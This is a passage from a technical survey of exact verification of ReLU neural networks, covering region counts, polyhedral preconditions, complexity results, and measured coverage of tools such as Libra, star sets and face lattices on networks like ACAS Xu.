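The bound is often too high because many activation patterns match no input. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the input space, and the activation patterns correspond to the regions between these boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, recall the classical formula for the number of regions. If m boundaries lie in general position in a space of d dimensions, there are

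C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions. For 20 ReLUs, the result depends heavily on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Patterns that occur | Share of 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 21,700 | 2% |
| 10 | 616,666 | 59% |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 | 100% |

Almost all patterns are impossible when the network has few inputs. If it has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, every pattern can occur somewhere in the input space, though a small region may still contain only a few.

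In deeper networks the boundaries of later ReLUs bend wherever they cross those of earlier ones, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number is much smaller for randomly initialised networks, under assumptions about the size of the gradients and the spread of the constants. If the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T × neurons)^d / d!, where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. The form of this bound doesn't depend on depth. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and counted regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space, the count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For 60 neurons that is about 1,800 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) conceivable on/off patterns.

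However, a slice has only two dimensions, while the digit images have 784. If a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's bound is again 2ⁿ. The number of regions can be large even with few inputs. Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic estimate for the whole input space is the number of neurons to the power d, divided by d!, where d is the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, this comes to about 20 billion regions, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

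Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021), in *DISCO Verification*, counted the regions of small networks trained to multiply numbers. Most had one or two orders of magnitude fewer regions than Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, but the count still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. (The number of inputs grew along with the networks.)

An analyser can't efficiently compute in advance how many regions to expect. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more, deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is already NP-hard. They also found six different definitions of a region in the literature, which matters when comparing published counts. One of their example networks has six ReLUs and two inputs.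 Of its 64 conceivable patterns, seven occur, five of those cover an area rather than a line or a point, and the network computes only three different linear formulas. A backward analysis that splits by pattern can therefore produce more pieces than the function itself has.

### Why a backward pass discovers them late

Whether a pattern is possible depends on the inputs, and a backward pass reaches the inputs last. Suppose the small network had another layer containing a ReLU with the weighted sum h1 + h2 − 5, and the output property allowed this ReLU to be active. On the input square, z1 and z2 are at most 2, so h1 + h2 is at most 4 and the ReLU is never active. A backward analyser that doesn't know this keeps a polyhedron for the active case, h1 + h2 ≥ 5. Undoing the first layer splits it into four pieces:

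- With both ReLUs active, the piece requires z1 + z2 ≥ 5, which means x1 ≥ 2.5.
- With only the first active, it requires x1 + x2 ≥ 5.
- With only the second active, it requires x1 − x2 ≥ 5.
- With neither active, it requires 0 ≥ 5, which is impossible.

The analyser can discard the fourth piece immediately. The other three are non-empty polyhedra and disappear only when the analyser intersects them with the input square. With more layers in between, each of these useless polyhedra could split again at every layer.

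The network that adds up ten absolute values has the same problem within a single layer. Its 20 weighted sums are x1, −x1, x2, −x2 and so on, but the analyser first treats them as 20 independent numbers. Every pattern except "all inactive" can then reach a total of 5, so 1,048,575 candidates are non-empty. Only the substitution step rules out x1 and −x1 both being positive. After that step, all but 1,024 candidates are empty or are flat slices that lie inside other candidates.

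A forward pass starts with the input region, so it can rule out impossible cases immediately. The method of Girard-Satabin and colleagues starts from a box of inputs and goes through the ReLUs one at a time. For each ReLU, a solver tests whether the active case and the inactive case are compatible with the constraints so far. If only one is possible, the method adds its constraint without splitting. Every partial pattern it keeps matches at least one input in the box, so the list is never longer than the final number of regions. With 20 ReLUs in one layer and two inputs, there are at most 211 regions and at most 2 × 20 × 211 = 8,440 solver tests.

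This enumeration can also produce an exact precondition. The network is linear on each region, so the analyser can substitute the region's formula into each of the D output polyhedra. The number of candidates falls from D × 2ⁿ to D × R, where R is the number of regions. For D = 1,024 and R = 211, that is 216,064 candidates instead of 1.07 billion. The list of regions doesn't depend on the output property, so the analyser can reuse it for other properties of the same network. But Girard-Satabin and colleagues found that building the list was the bottleneck of their method.

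A small input region makes a forward pass much easier because it fixes the status of many ReLUs. On the square around (0.8, 0.1) with ε = 0.2, both ReLUs of the small network are active, so there is only one region. Computing a precondition for the whole input space doesn't have this advantage. However, a backward pass can discard patterns that are incompatible with the output property, as with the seven candidates in the two-range example, whereas a forward enumeration also lists the regions where the property fails.

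An analysis can also run a quick forward pass with boxes first, which gives a range for every hidden value. The backward pass can then intersect its polyhedra with these ranges at every layer. In the example above, the range h1 + h2 ≤ 4 eliminates the active case before it splits. This loses nothing within the input region, because every input there produces hidden values inside the computed ranges.

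### The cost of each polyhedron

Each polyhedron also gains inequalities as it is propagated backwards. Undoing a weighted sum adds none, but every ReLU adds one, either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. At the end, the input box adds two for each input. If the property is that an ACAS Xu network chooses one particular advisory over the other four, a single final polyhedron has 314 inequalities in only five variables: 4 from the property, 300 from the ReLUs and 10 from the input box.

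Many of these inequalities are usually redundant. In the small network, the piece for class 1 with both ReLUs active has seven inequalities, three from the analysis and four from the input square, but it is a quadrilateral and needs only four. The analyser tests an inequality by solving a linear programme that maximises its left-hand side subject to all the others. If the maximum stays within the inequality's limit, the inequality is redundant. Removing every redundant inequality from the ACAS Xu polyhedron would take up to 314 linear programmes, whereas testing whether the polyhedron is empty takes one. Each linear programme takes polynomial time, so the main difficulty is their number. If an emptiness test took one millisecond, 1.07 billion of them would take about twelve days.

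Comparing polyhedra with each other takes more computation. To check whether P lies inside Q, the analyser solves up to one linear programme for each of Q's inequalities, maximising the inequality's left-hand side over P. A list of a million polyhedra has about 10¹² ordered pairs (P, Q).

Many polyhedra are also unbounded until the analyser applies the input box, because an inactive ReLU puts no lower limit on its input. An unbounded polyhedron can have infinite volume, so the analyser can't yet rank the polyhedra by size or estimate how much of the preimage each one covers.

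Converting a list of inequalities into vertices and rays can take exponential time. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella (2009), in *Exact Join Detection for Convex Polyhedra and Other Numerical Abstractions*, note that the conversion algorithms are still practical for many program analyses. An exact backward pass can avoid conversion because all its steps work on inequalities.

### Reducing the number of polyhedra

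The simplest remedy is to drop every polyhedron that lies inside another, which leaves the union unchanged. In the network with ten absolute values, this removes all the flat slices and leaves the 1,024 necessary polyhedra.

An analyser can also merge two polyhedra when their union is convex. The join then adds no points, and Bagnara and colleagues point out that such an exact join is a safe under-approximation of the union. To check whether a join is exact, the analyser can proceed as follows:

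1. Keep the inequalities of P that hold on all of Q, and the inequalities of Q that hold on all of P. Together they define a polyhedron E that contains both.
2. For each discarded inequality of P and each discarded inequality of Q, test whether some point of E violates both.
3. If there is no such point for any pair, then every point of E lies in P or in Q, so E is exactly their union and can replace them.

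For example, take the inputs that the small network assigns to class 2, including ties. With both ReLUs active, the piece is z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 and z1 + z2 ≤ 1. With only the first active, it is 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1 and z2 ≤ 0. The first step discards z2 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 and keeps 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1 and z1 + z2 ≤ 1. No point violates both discarded inequalities, so the two pieces merge. Two more merges combine all four class-2 pieces into one polyhedron. In the two-range example, the same procedure reduces the nine polyhedra to four. None of the three pieces for class 1 can merge, because each contains a point that needs its own polyhedron.

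The procedure uses only linear programmes and takes polynomial time for each pair, but checking pairs can miss larger groups whose union is convex. For example, straight cuts from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles. No two of these have a convex union, but all three together do. Bagnara and colleagues therefore distinguish pairwise merged sets from fully merged sets, in which no group of two or more polyhedra has a convex union. Full merging can involve checking many more combinations.

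The analyser doesn't have to check every pair of polyhedra for a convex union. If two full-dimensional polyhedra overlap only on their boundaries and their union is convex, they must share a whole face. Before the substitution step, two pieces of a polyhedron that a layer has split by activation pattern can share a whole face only if their patterns differ in a single ReLU. For 20 ReLUs, that leaves about 10 million of the 550 billion pairs to check.

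If the list is still too long, the analyser can limit the number of disjuncts, but whether this is safe depends on how it enforces the limit. *Succinct Representations for Abstract Interpretation Combined Analysis Algorithms and Experimental Evaluation* (Henry, Monniaux and Moy, 2012) describes the same difficulty in ordinary programs, where the number of disjuncts can grow exponentially with the number of successive tests. Program analysers often control this growth with heuristics that join some of the disjuncts. The extra points that joining can add are acceptable in the usual backward analysis, which computes a superset of the states that can lead to a given result. They are not acceptable in a sufficient precondition, because the hull of the class-1 pieces also contains class-2 inputs.

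Henry and colleagues also avoid a long explicit list, by storing the possible paths through a program as a logical formula and using a solver to produce individual paths only when the analysis needs them. This saves memory and time, but the analysis still computes supersets, so its joins remain unsuitable for a sufficient precondition.

The analyser can enforce a limit safely by dropping polyhedra instead of joining them. The share of the preimage lost this way varies. Girard-Satabin and colleagues sampled 10,000 random inputs and found that, for some networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70% of them, so a few well-chosen polyhedra can sometimes cover much of the input space. Choosing them during a backward pass is difficult because some may turn out to lie outside the input region. An analyser that kept only those would end with an empty precondition, which is sound but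 useless.

| Operation | Effect on the union | Sound for acceptable inputs? | Sound for bad inputs, before taking the complement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop empty or contained polyhedra | none | yes | yes |
| merge when the union is convex | none | yes | yes |
| drop other polyhedra | smaller | yes | no |
| join to stay below a limit | can become larger | no | yes |

### Deciding, counting and listing

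No known method avoids exponential growth in every case, because the underlying decision problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given polyhedron leads to an output in another given polyhedron. NP-completeness means that a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and that a polynomial-time method for finding solutions would give one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the earlier proofs of this result.

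One flaw in the original proof by Guy Katz and colleagues was that it used an input vector as the proposed solution without showing that a suitable vector with a reasonably short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange use an activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear programme can check whether a suitable input exists. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit k, there are at most 2ᵏ patterns to try, so the problem takes polynomial time.

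The other flaw was in the hardness proof, which translates a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input that should be 0 or 1, but the original construction also accepted values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLUs that compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

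Robustness verification is the opposite problem, deciding whether all inputs in a region satisfy the property, so it is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard even when the network has one hidden layer and the property is only that a single output stays at or below a threshold. The result holds for any fixed input region that contains an open set, so choosing a smaller box doesn't remove the worst case.

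Counting the inputs that violate a property is harder still, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is #P-complete. The paper assumes a discrete input space because a continuous region usually contains infinitely many violations. In one of its examples, two inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 give 10,201 combinations, of which 8,951 violate the property. The proof matches violating inputs one-to-one with the assignments that make a logical formula true. Marzari and colleagues later cite this result for the #P-hardness of exact preimages.

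The same argument extends to lists of polyhedra over continuous inputs. In Sälzer and Lange's repaired construction, the preimage consists of isolated points, one for each assignment that makes the formula true. A polyhedron inside the preimage can contain only one of these points, so removing duplicates from the complete list would give a count of the assignments.

NP-hardness and #P-hardness rule out fast algorithms only if certain widely believed conjectures are true. The result for the network with absolute values doesn't depend on any conjecture. With m inputs, the network's exact precondition requires 2ᵐ polyhedra, so any method that writes them out takes exponential time.

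### What the results imply for typical networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, they show that no efficient method works for every network, but not that a particular trained network is hard to analyse. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, and training might never produce anything similar.

Hard cases can survive a little random noise in the weights, so they need not depend on exact coincidences between weights. Soltanalian (2026) shows this mathematically in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. In the paper's setting, an adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian builds a network from a formula with m clauses so that the network's largest output is one third of the maximum number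 of clauses that can be true at once. The formulas are either completely satisfiable or always leave at least a tenth of their clauses false. The gap between the largest outputs in these two cases grows in proportion to m and almost always exceeds the total effect of the noise, which changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

As a result, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every such noisy network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

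*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that essentially no method scales better with the number of inputs than simply enumerating the regions. Small weights and few connections don't help in general, even with one hidden layer. A network would need a very specific structure to guarantee few regions that are easy to list.

One alternative in the same paper is to use special architectures, such as networks whose output is always a convex function of the input. If the property is that this output stays below a threshold, the precondition doesn't need a union of polyhedra. Training can also reduce the number of regions. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried adding a penalty that pushes region boundaries away from the training data. In some cases this reduced the number of regions by one or two orders of magnitude, but it made the networks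 less accurate.

### Security properties with other quantifiers

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) extended the classification to eight security properties. Several are as hard to decide as ordinary verification. For ReLU networks, it is coNP-complete to decide whether an output never falls when a chosen input rises, whether changing a protected attribute never changes the class, or whether the output is independent of a secret part of the input.

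One of the eight problems is to decide whether all inputs in the preimage of a given output set lie within a distance δ of each other. If they do, an observer of the output could locate the input to within δ. This problem is also coNP-complete, so even the width of a preimage is hard to bound. Wurm's proof relies on cases where the preimage is empty, and the difficulty for preimages known to be non-empty remains open.

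Detecting a backdoor is harder. It means deciding whether some trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, forces a chosen class whatever the rest of the image contains. Because the problem combines "there is a trigger" with "for all images", it is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Wurm proves that it is complete for that level when the trigger's values come from a finite list. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method can always solve it with polynomially many robustness queries.

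Uncertain weights cause a different problem. If a hardware fault can change the weights, the analyser must treat both weights and inputs as unknowns, so weighted sums contain products of unknowns. For one weight w and one input x, the condition w·x ≥ 1 has a curved boundary, which no finite set of polyhedra can describe exactly. Wurm shows that deciding whether a fault within given limits can cause a bad output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, provided they can use the same stored weight in two places. When the weights of such networks are known, backward analysis has no cases to split and ordinary verification takes polynomial time.

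## How large a network has exact backward analysis handled?

The most detailed measurements of how large a network an exact analyser can handle in practice come from Libra, the fairness analyser that Urban and colleagues built. Libra has analysed the whole input space of networks with 20 ReLUs, but with 40 ReLUs it covered little more than a third.

### From input regions to fairness

Libra checks for what Urban and colleagues call causal fairness, which means that a network's output class never depends on a sensitive input, such as a person's age or gender. Unlike local robustness, causal fairness lets the sensitive input change by any amount and applies to all inputs, not just those near a given one. The results still matter for robustness because Libra has to compute the input region of each class, which it does by working backwards with sets of polyhedra.

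The network is fair if these regions do not overlap once Libra ignores the sensitive input. Suppose x2 is the sensitive input in the small network. For each x1 with 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, some value of x2 gives class 1, and for each x1 with −1 ≤ x1 < 1/2, some value of x2 gives class 2. The regions therefore overlap where 0 ≤ x1 < 1/2, so the class depends on x2 in a quarter of the input square. The network is fair in the rest of the square, where it gives class 2 for negative x1 and class 1 for x1 ≥ 1/2.

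### A forward pass to reduce the cases

Computing the regions directly would mean considering both cases of every ReLU. Libra avoids many of these cases with a cheap forward pass that divides the input space into boxes, called partitions:

1. Start with the whole input space as one partition.
2. Compute a range for every neuron. The ranges give a partial activation pattern, which lists the ReLUs that are always active or always inactive in this partition and leaves the rest undecided.
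3. If only one class is possible, the partition is fair and needs no backward pass.
4. If at most U ReLUs are undecided, keep the partition for the backward pass, which then has at most 2^U activation patterns to consider.
5. Otherwise, halve the partition along one of the non-sensitive inputs and return to step 2. If the partition has already reached the smallest permitted width, L, exclude it.

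Libra gives no result for an excluded partition, but a user can resume the analysis with a larger U or a smaller L. Libra never splits the sensitive input, so two inputs that differ only in that value lie in the same partition. This makes the partitions independent, so Libra can analyze them on separate processors.

Several partitions often share a backward pass. Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides on credit applications from the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The network has four ReLUs, and the limits are U = 2 and L = 0.25. Three ReLUs are always active for amounts up to 0.5, and two of those three are always active for amounts from 0.5 to 0.75. A backward pass that fixes only these two ReLUs is valid for both partitions, so Libra runs it once for both. Above 0.75, all four ReLUs are undecided, which exceeds U. Libra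 leaves this quarter of the input space unanalysed because the partition's width is already the minimum, L. The backward pass shows that age never affects the decision for amounts up to 0.5 but sometimes does for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75.

The choice of U can determine how much of the input space the analysis can handle. In the small network, x2 alone can change the sign of both weighted sums for any x1 strictly between −1 and 1, so splitting x1 never fixes either ReLU. With U = 1, L = 0.25 and boxes for the forward pass, Libra's method would settle only the strip from x1 = −1 to −0.75, which is 12.5% of the square. With U = 2, it would accept the entire square and leave all four activation patterns to the backward pass. An analyser that computes a robustness precondition doesn't have this difficulty, because it is allowed to split every input.

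Libra offers three abstract domains for the forward pass: boxes, DeepPoly, and a symbolic domain that combines boxes with formulas for the neurons' values, so that some terms can cancel before Libra computes a range. The backward pass is exact for real-number arithmetic, but Libra can overstate the share of biased inputs because it measures that share by drawing a box around each biased region.

### Coverage on census data

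For the main scaling test, Urban and colleagues trained networks on the Adult Census data, which records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks had 23 inputs, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and classified at least 78% of people correctly. Larger networks, with up to 100 layers of 100 neurons, were no more accurate. The analysis ran for at most 13 hours on a 12-core machine. L was 0.5, so an input scaled to between 0 and 1 could be halved once.

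The table gives the highest coverage for each network, always at U = 10. Coverage is the share of the input space for which Libra completed the analysis, whether it found the network fair or biased there.

| ReLUs | Layers | Coverage of the input space | Completed partitions | Partitions for the backward pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 56 min |
| 12 | 4 of 3 | 99.06% | 307 | 182 | 1 h 14 min |
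| 20 | 4 of 5 | 89.27% | 1,435 | 1,157 | over 13 h |
| 40 | 4 of 10 | 37.19% | 880 | 75 | 11 h 32 min |
| 45 | 9 of 5 | 49.62% | 714 | 294 | 3 h 23 min |

The result for ten ReLUs is the closest to a purely backward analysis. Because U equals the number of ReLUs, Libra accepted the whole input space immediately, and the backward pass had to consider up to 1,024 activation patterns for each class. This took 56 minutes. If the time doubled with each additional ReLU, 20 ReLUs would take about 40 days.

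With 40 ReLUs, most of the coverage came from the forward pass, which settled 805 of the 880 completed partitions without a backward pass. Raising U from 4 to 10 increased coverage only from 34.62% to 37.19%, while the time rose from seven minutes to more than eleven hours. The choice of forward domain affected coverage much more. Boxes covered at most 0.80%, compared with at most 37.19% for the symbolic domain.

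The network with 45 ReLUs got higher coverage than the one with 40, so the total number of ReLUs alone doesn't determine coverage. The 45-ReLU network's narrower layers may explain the difference, but so could the particular weights that training produced.

Coverage also depends on L. For a census network with 20 ReLUs in the same arrangement, Libra covered 99.9% of the input space in an hour and a half with L = 0.25 and U = 2. It completed 15,445 partitions, of which 3,481 needed a backward pass. These were grouped into 40 patterns.

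With L = 0, Libra can split partitions as finely as necessary, and it covered the whole input space of several other networks with 20 ReLUs. Some of these networks predicted creditworthiness from German data. Urban and colleagues trained some of them on fair data and others on data in which they had randomly given bad ratings to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000. For loans above €1,000, the median share of the input space with age bias was about 7% after training on fair data and 23% after training on biased data. Analyzing these loans took between 38 seconds and almost 17 hours, depending on the network and the forward domain. On another dataset, about the risk of reoffending, the slowest query for a network with 20 ReLUs took nearly 71 hours.

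A more precise forward pass can save most of this time. On a 20-ReLU network for Japanese credit data, with L = 0 and U = 4, all three domains led to full coverage. The analysis took over six hours with boxes, 40 minutes with the symbolic domain and 17 minutes with DeepPoly, because the number of partitions that needed a backward pass fell from 15,446 to 885 and then to 425. Additional processors help less. The same experiments took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long on average on four cores as on twelve, depending on the domain. Even if tripling the cores cut the time to a third, that would only compensate for one or two more undecided ReLUs.

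### Why larger networks sometimes needed no backward pass

Urban and colleagues also report results for networks with 320 and 1,280 ReLUs, but these come almost entirely from the forward pass. They restricted the census analysis to smaller and smaller groups of people, with L set to 0.25 and U to a tenth of the number of ReLUs. The table shows the results with the symbolic domain. Coverage is measured within the region in the column heading, and the number in brackets is the number of activation patterns, mostly partial, that the backward pass had to explore.

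| ReLUs | Whole input space | 8.3% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% in 1 h 29 min (40) | 100% in 18 min (13) | 100% in 5 min (9) |
| 80 | 61.4% in 10 h 25 min (73) | 95.5% in over 13 h (25) | 99.3% in 4 min (0) |
| 320 | 24.3% in 9 h 42 min (0) | 88.3% in 1 h 37 min (0) | 98.2% in 21 min (0) |
| 1,280 | no result in 13 h | no result in 13 h | 98.7% in 3 h 32 min (0) |

A zero means that Libra found no partition that both needed a backward pass and was simple enough to get one. On the 320-ReLU network, every partition either had only one possible class or still had more than 32 undecided ReLUs at the smallest permitted width. Across all queries and forward domains for the two largest networks, the backward pass had patterns to explore in only one case, the 320-ReLU network on half the input space with DeepPoly, where there were four.

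The limits would not have kept the backward pass manageable if it had been needed. A tenth of 1,280 ReLUs is 128, so Libra would have accepted a partition with up to 2¹²⁸ activation patterns.

The size of the input region affected coverage more than the size of the network. On the smallest region in the table, coverage stayed above 98% as the number of ReLUs rose from 20 to 1,280, but on the whole input space it fell from 99.9% to zero. A small region fixes the status of more ReLUs, and the outputs often vary too little within it to change the class. Small regions also leave fewer inputs free. The 1% region, for example, contains only white people aged up to 53.5 who work in the private sector, which fixes all the inputs that encode race and type of employment.

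Larger networks still take longer to analyze, because each forward pass has more neurons to process. On the 1% region, the analysis took about 44 times as long for 1,280 ReLUs as for 20.

### Exact preimages for collision avoidance

In their 2020 workshop paper *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret computed the preimages of the five advisories a network gives pilots for avoiding another aircraft, the same five that ACAS Xu gives. Their network has three inputs: the two coordinates of the other aircraft's relative position and the angle of approach. For the published map, they fixed the angle, which left two inputs and a single layer of 16 ReLUs.

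Sixteen ReLUs have 65,536 conceivable activation patterns, but at most 137 of them can occur with two inputs, by the formula for the number of regions that flat boundaries create. If the angle also varied, the maximum would be 697.

Matoba and Fleuret made the problem easier by training a smaller network. An earlier network for the same task had five layers of 25 neurons and learned a score for every advisory. They trained theirs to predict the best advisory directly, and used the symmetry between left and right so it had to learn only half the angles. With these changes, a single layer of 24 neurons was more than 97% accurate, about as good as the earlier network. They chose a 16-neuron version to simplify the computation, and it was about 96% accurate.

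The preimages help determine whether two aircraft could come too close if the pilot keeps following the advice. An existing method divides the input space into small cells and follows every advisory that the network might give in each cell. It treats a cell on a decision boundary as leading to several advisories, so it includes situations that can't occur. With 200 divisions for each of the three inputs, or eight million cells, about 1% of the cells still lie on a boundary, and the error can grow from one time step to the next. Exact preimages avoid this error, and the analyser computes them only once for each advisory.

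Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage is about as hard as verifying a property. This may be true in the worst case, where both can take exponential time. But in practice a verifier can stop at the first counterexample, while computing an exact preimage requires finding every piece.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) includes exact results for a related system of nine networks that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network has four inputs, one layer of 21 ReLUs and nine outputs. The experiment fixed the other aircraft's climb rate and varied the other three inputs. The exact preimage of one advisory had 131 polytopes on average, far fewer than the maximum of 1,562 regions for 21 ReLUs and three inputs. Computing it took on average 564 times as long as the paper's approximate method, which needed less than 20 seconds for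 each network.

### Star sets and face lattices

Exact forward analyses have handled much larger networks, partly because they store polyhedra in a more convenient form. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a verification tool that supports several such forms. The tool's ordinary polyhedral method timed out in most cases on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, largely because it had to convert between vertices and inequalities.

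Star sets let a forward analysis avoid these conversions, as backward substitution already does. Like a zonotope, a star set consists of a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the multipliers, whereas in a zonotope each multiplier lies between −1 and 1. A weighted sum changes only the centre and the vectors, and an intersection with a half-space adds one inequality on the multipliers.

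For the square of inputs within 0.4 of (0, 0), the small network's first layer produces the star set

a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, −1), with a1 and a2 between −0.4 and 0.4.

If the first ReLU is active, the analyser adds the inequality a1 + a2 ≥ 0. If it is inactive, the analyser adds a1 + a2 ≤ 0 and sets the first coordinate of both vectors to 0. The multipliers here are the inputs x1 and x2, so each piece also records which inputs produce it. The analyser may have to solve linear programmes to decide whether a ReLU splits a star set, and as their number grows, solving them takes up the largest share of the running time.

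*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) replaces these linear programmes with a simple check of the vertices. For the same square, z1 is 0.8 at one corner, −0.8 at the opposite corner and 0 at the other two. Because both signs occur, the ReLU splits the square into two triangles. To build the pieces, the analyser uses a face lattice, which stores all the faces of a polytope, from its vertices and edges upwards, and records which faces contain which. It can then find the edges and larger faces that the boundary z1 = 0 cuts, and build both pieces without recomputing them from inequalities.

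The disadvantage is the number of faces. An n-dimensional box has 3ⁿ faces, counting the box itself, which is 243 for five inputs but about 10³⁷⁴ for a 784-pixel image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the structure becomes complicated in high dimensions.

In their tests on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, face lattices took 511 seconds in total for property 3 and star sets took 7,457. Part of the gap is due to the version of the star-set software, since Tran and colleagues report 1,371 seconds for an improved version on the same model of processor. For property 1, which covers a much larger input region, star sets exceeded the five-hour limit on 31 of the networks. Face lattices completed all 45 but took 31,312 seconds, about 106 times as long as for property 4 on the same networks. The size of the input region therefore affects the running time of exact forward analysis too.

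Yang and colleagues also compared the two forms on networks with few inputs:

| Inputs | Layers | ReLUs | Pieces | Face lattices | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 25 s | 635 s |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 803 s | over 10 h |
| 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 s | 1,824 s |
| 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 s | 1,690 s |
| 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 s | over 10 h |

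Wherever both methods finished, they produced the same number of pieces. For the two networks with one layer, the counts also include cuts from dividing the input region into 1,024 parts for parallel processing. A better representation reduces the computation each piece needs, but the network and the input region determine how many pieces an exact analysis has to distinguish. The table also shows that an exact analysis can handle thousands of ReLUs when the network has two or three inputs. The network with 2,292 ReLUs has no more pieces than the one with 1,427.

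Such a forward analysis can return an exact precondition, as enumerating regions can, because Yang and colleagues store each piece's part of the input region with its linear formula. For one ACAS Xu network, the inputs that violate property 2 formed a union of 104 polytopes, and all other inputs in the region satisfy the property.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) presents an exact method that finds the network's linear regions one at a time, moving from each region to its neighbours, instead of working layer by layer. On property 3 of ACAS Xu, this helped with networks that violate the property, because the search can stop at the first violation. To prove a property or compute a complete preimage, the method still has to visit every relevant region.

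### What one tropical polyhedron can hold

A set may need fewer tropical polyhedra than ordinary ones because a single tropical polyhedron can describe a non-convex region. Tropical inequalities use the maximum in place of addition, and addition in place of multiplication. The ReLU function max(z, 0) is linear in this arithmetic, so one tropical polyhedron can represent both halves of a ReLU's graph exactly, where two ordinary polyhedra would be needed. In general, a tropical polyhedron is a union of zones, which are polyhedra that bound only single variables and differences between pairs of variables. Tropical polyhedra suit classifiers because the comparison of two outputs, y1 ≥ y2, is a bound of this kind.

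The disadvantage is that ordinary weighted sums are no longer linear. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (Goubault, Palumby and colleagues, 2021) approximates them. In an example with two inputs and two ReLUs, the computed set of outputs had 2.5 times the area of the exact set. Splitting the range of one input in half reduced the ratio to 1.5, and further splitting reduced it to 1.25. The method proved that one output stays below a limit for a range of inputs near zero, which cannot be proved using a single convex set that covers the whole input square.

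Tropical polyhedra can also be less precise than ordinary ones. On the line x1 = 0, the small network's hidden values form an L with ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A tropical polyhedron that contains these two points must also contain their coordinate-wise maximum, (1, 1). The smallest one containing the L is therefore the unit square, which has twice the area of the ordinary convex hull. A single tropical polyhedron can't represent the class-1 preimage exactly either, since one that contains (0, 1) and (0, −1) also contains the class-2 input (0, 0).

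### Work since Libra

Later work by Caterina Urban's group has mainly improved Libra's forward pass. *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (Urban, 2025) presents results for a network that warns of runway overruns, from a collaboration with Airbus. The network has six inputs, including the aircraft's weight and speed, and 12 ReLUs. The analysis checks whether the warning can change when only the altitude changes, which is the same type of property as causal fairness.

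One improvement, from 2021, is a product of abstract domains, which runs several domains together so that they share bounds. Another, ReCIPH, from 2022, changes how the analyser chooses the next input to split. With L = 0.5 and U = 6, the original method with boxes covered 84.4% of the input space in 65 seconds. The product covered 100% in 2.1 seconds, and adding ReCIPH reduced the time to 1.6 seconds. With the product, lowering U to 2 changed neither the coverage nor the time, which suggests that the forward pass settled nearly every partition.

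The group has also used the underlying idea, that some inputs have no effect on a program's result, to detect test data that leaks into a model's training data and to measure how strongly an input affects a program. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, including Urban, 2026) develops a general theory of how changes in a property of the input affect a property of the output. When the paper's condition allows no change in the output property, it implies a form of robustness to perturbations of any size. The paper contributes definitions and proof rules rather than a way to analyse larger networks.

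In September 2025, Urban still gave the 2020 figures for the networks with 80, 320 and 1,280 ReLUs. The largest networks for which the group has reported complete coverage of the input space have 20 ReLUs, and even that analysis relied partly on a forward pass. Exact preimages for networks with hundreds of ReLUs come from forward enumeration and cover only limited input regions.

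## Can linear bounds and selective splitting give preconditions with fewer polyhedra?

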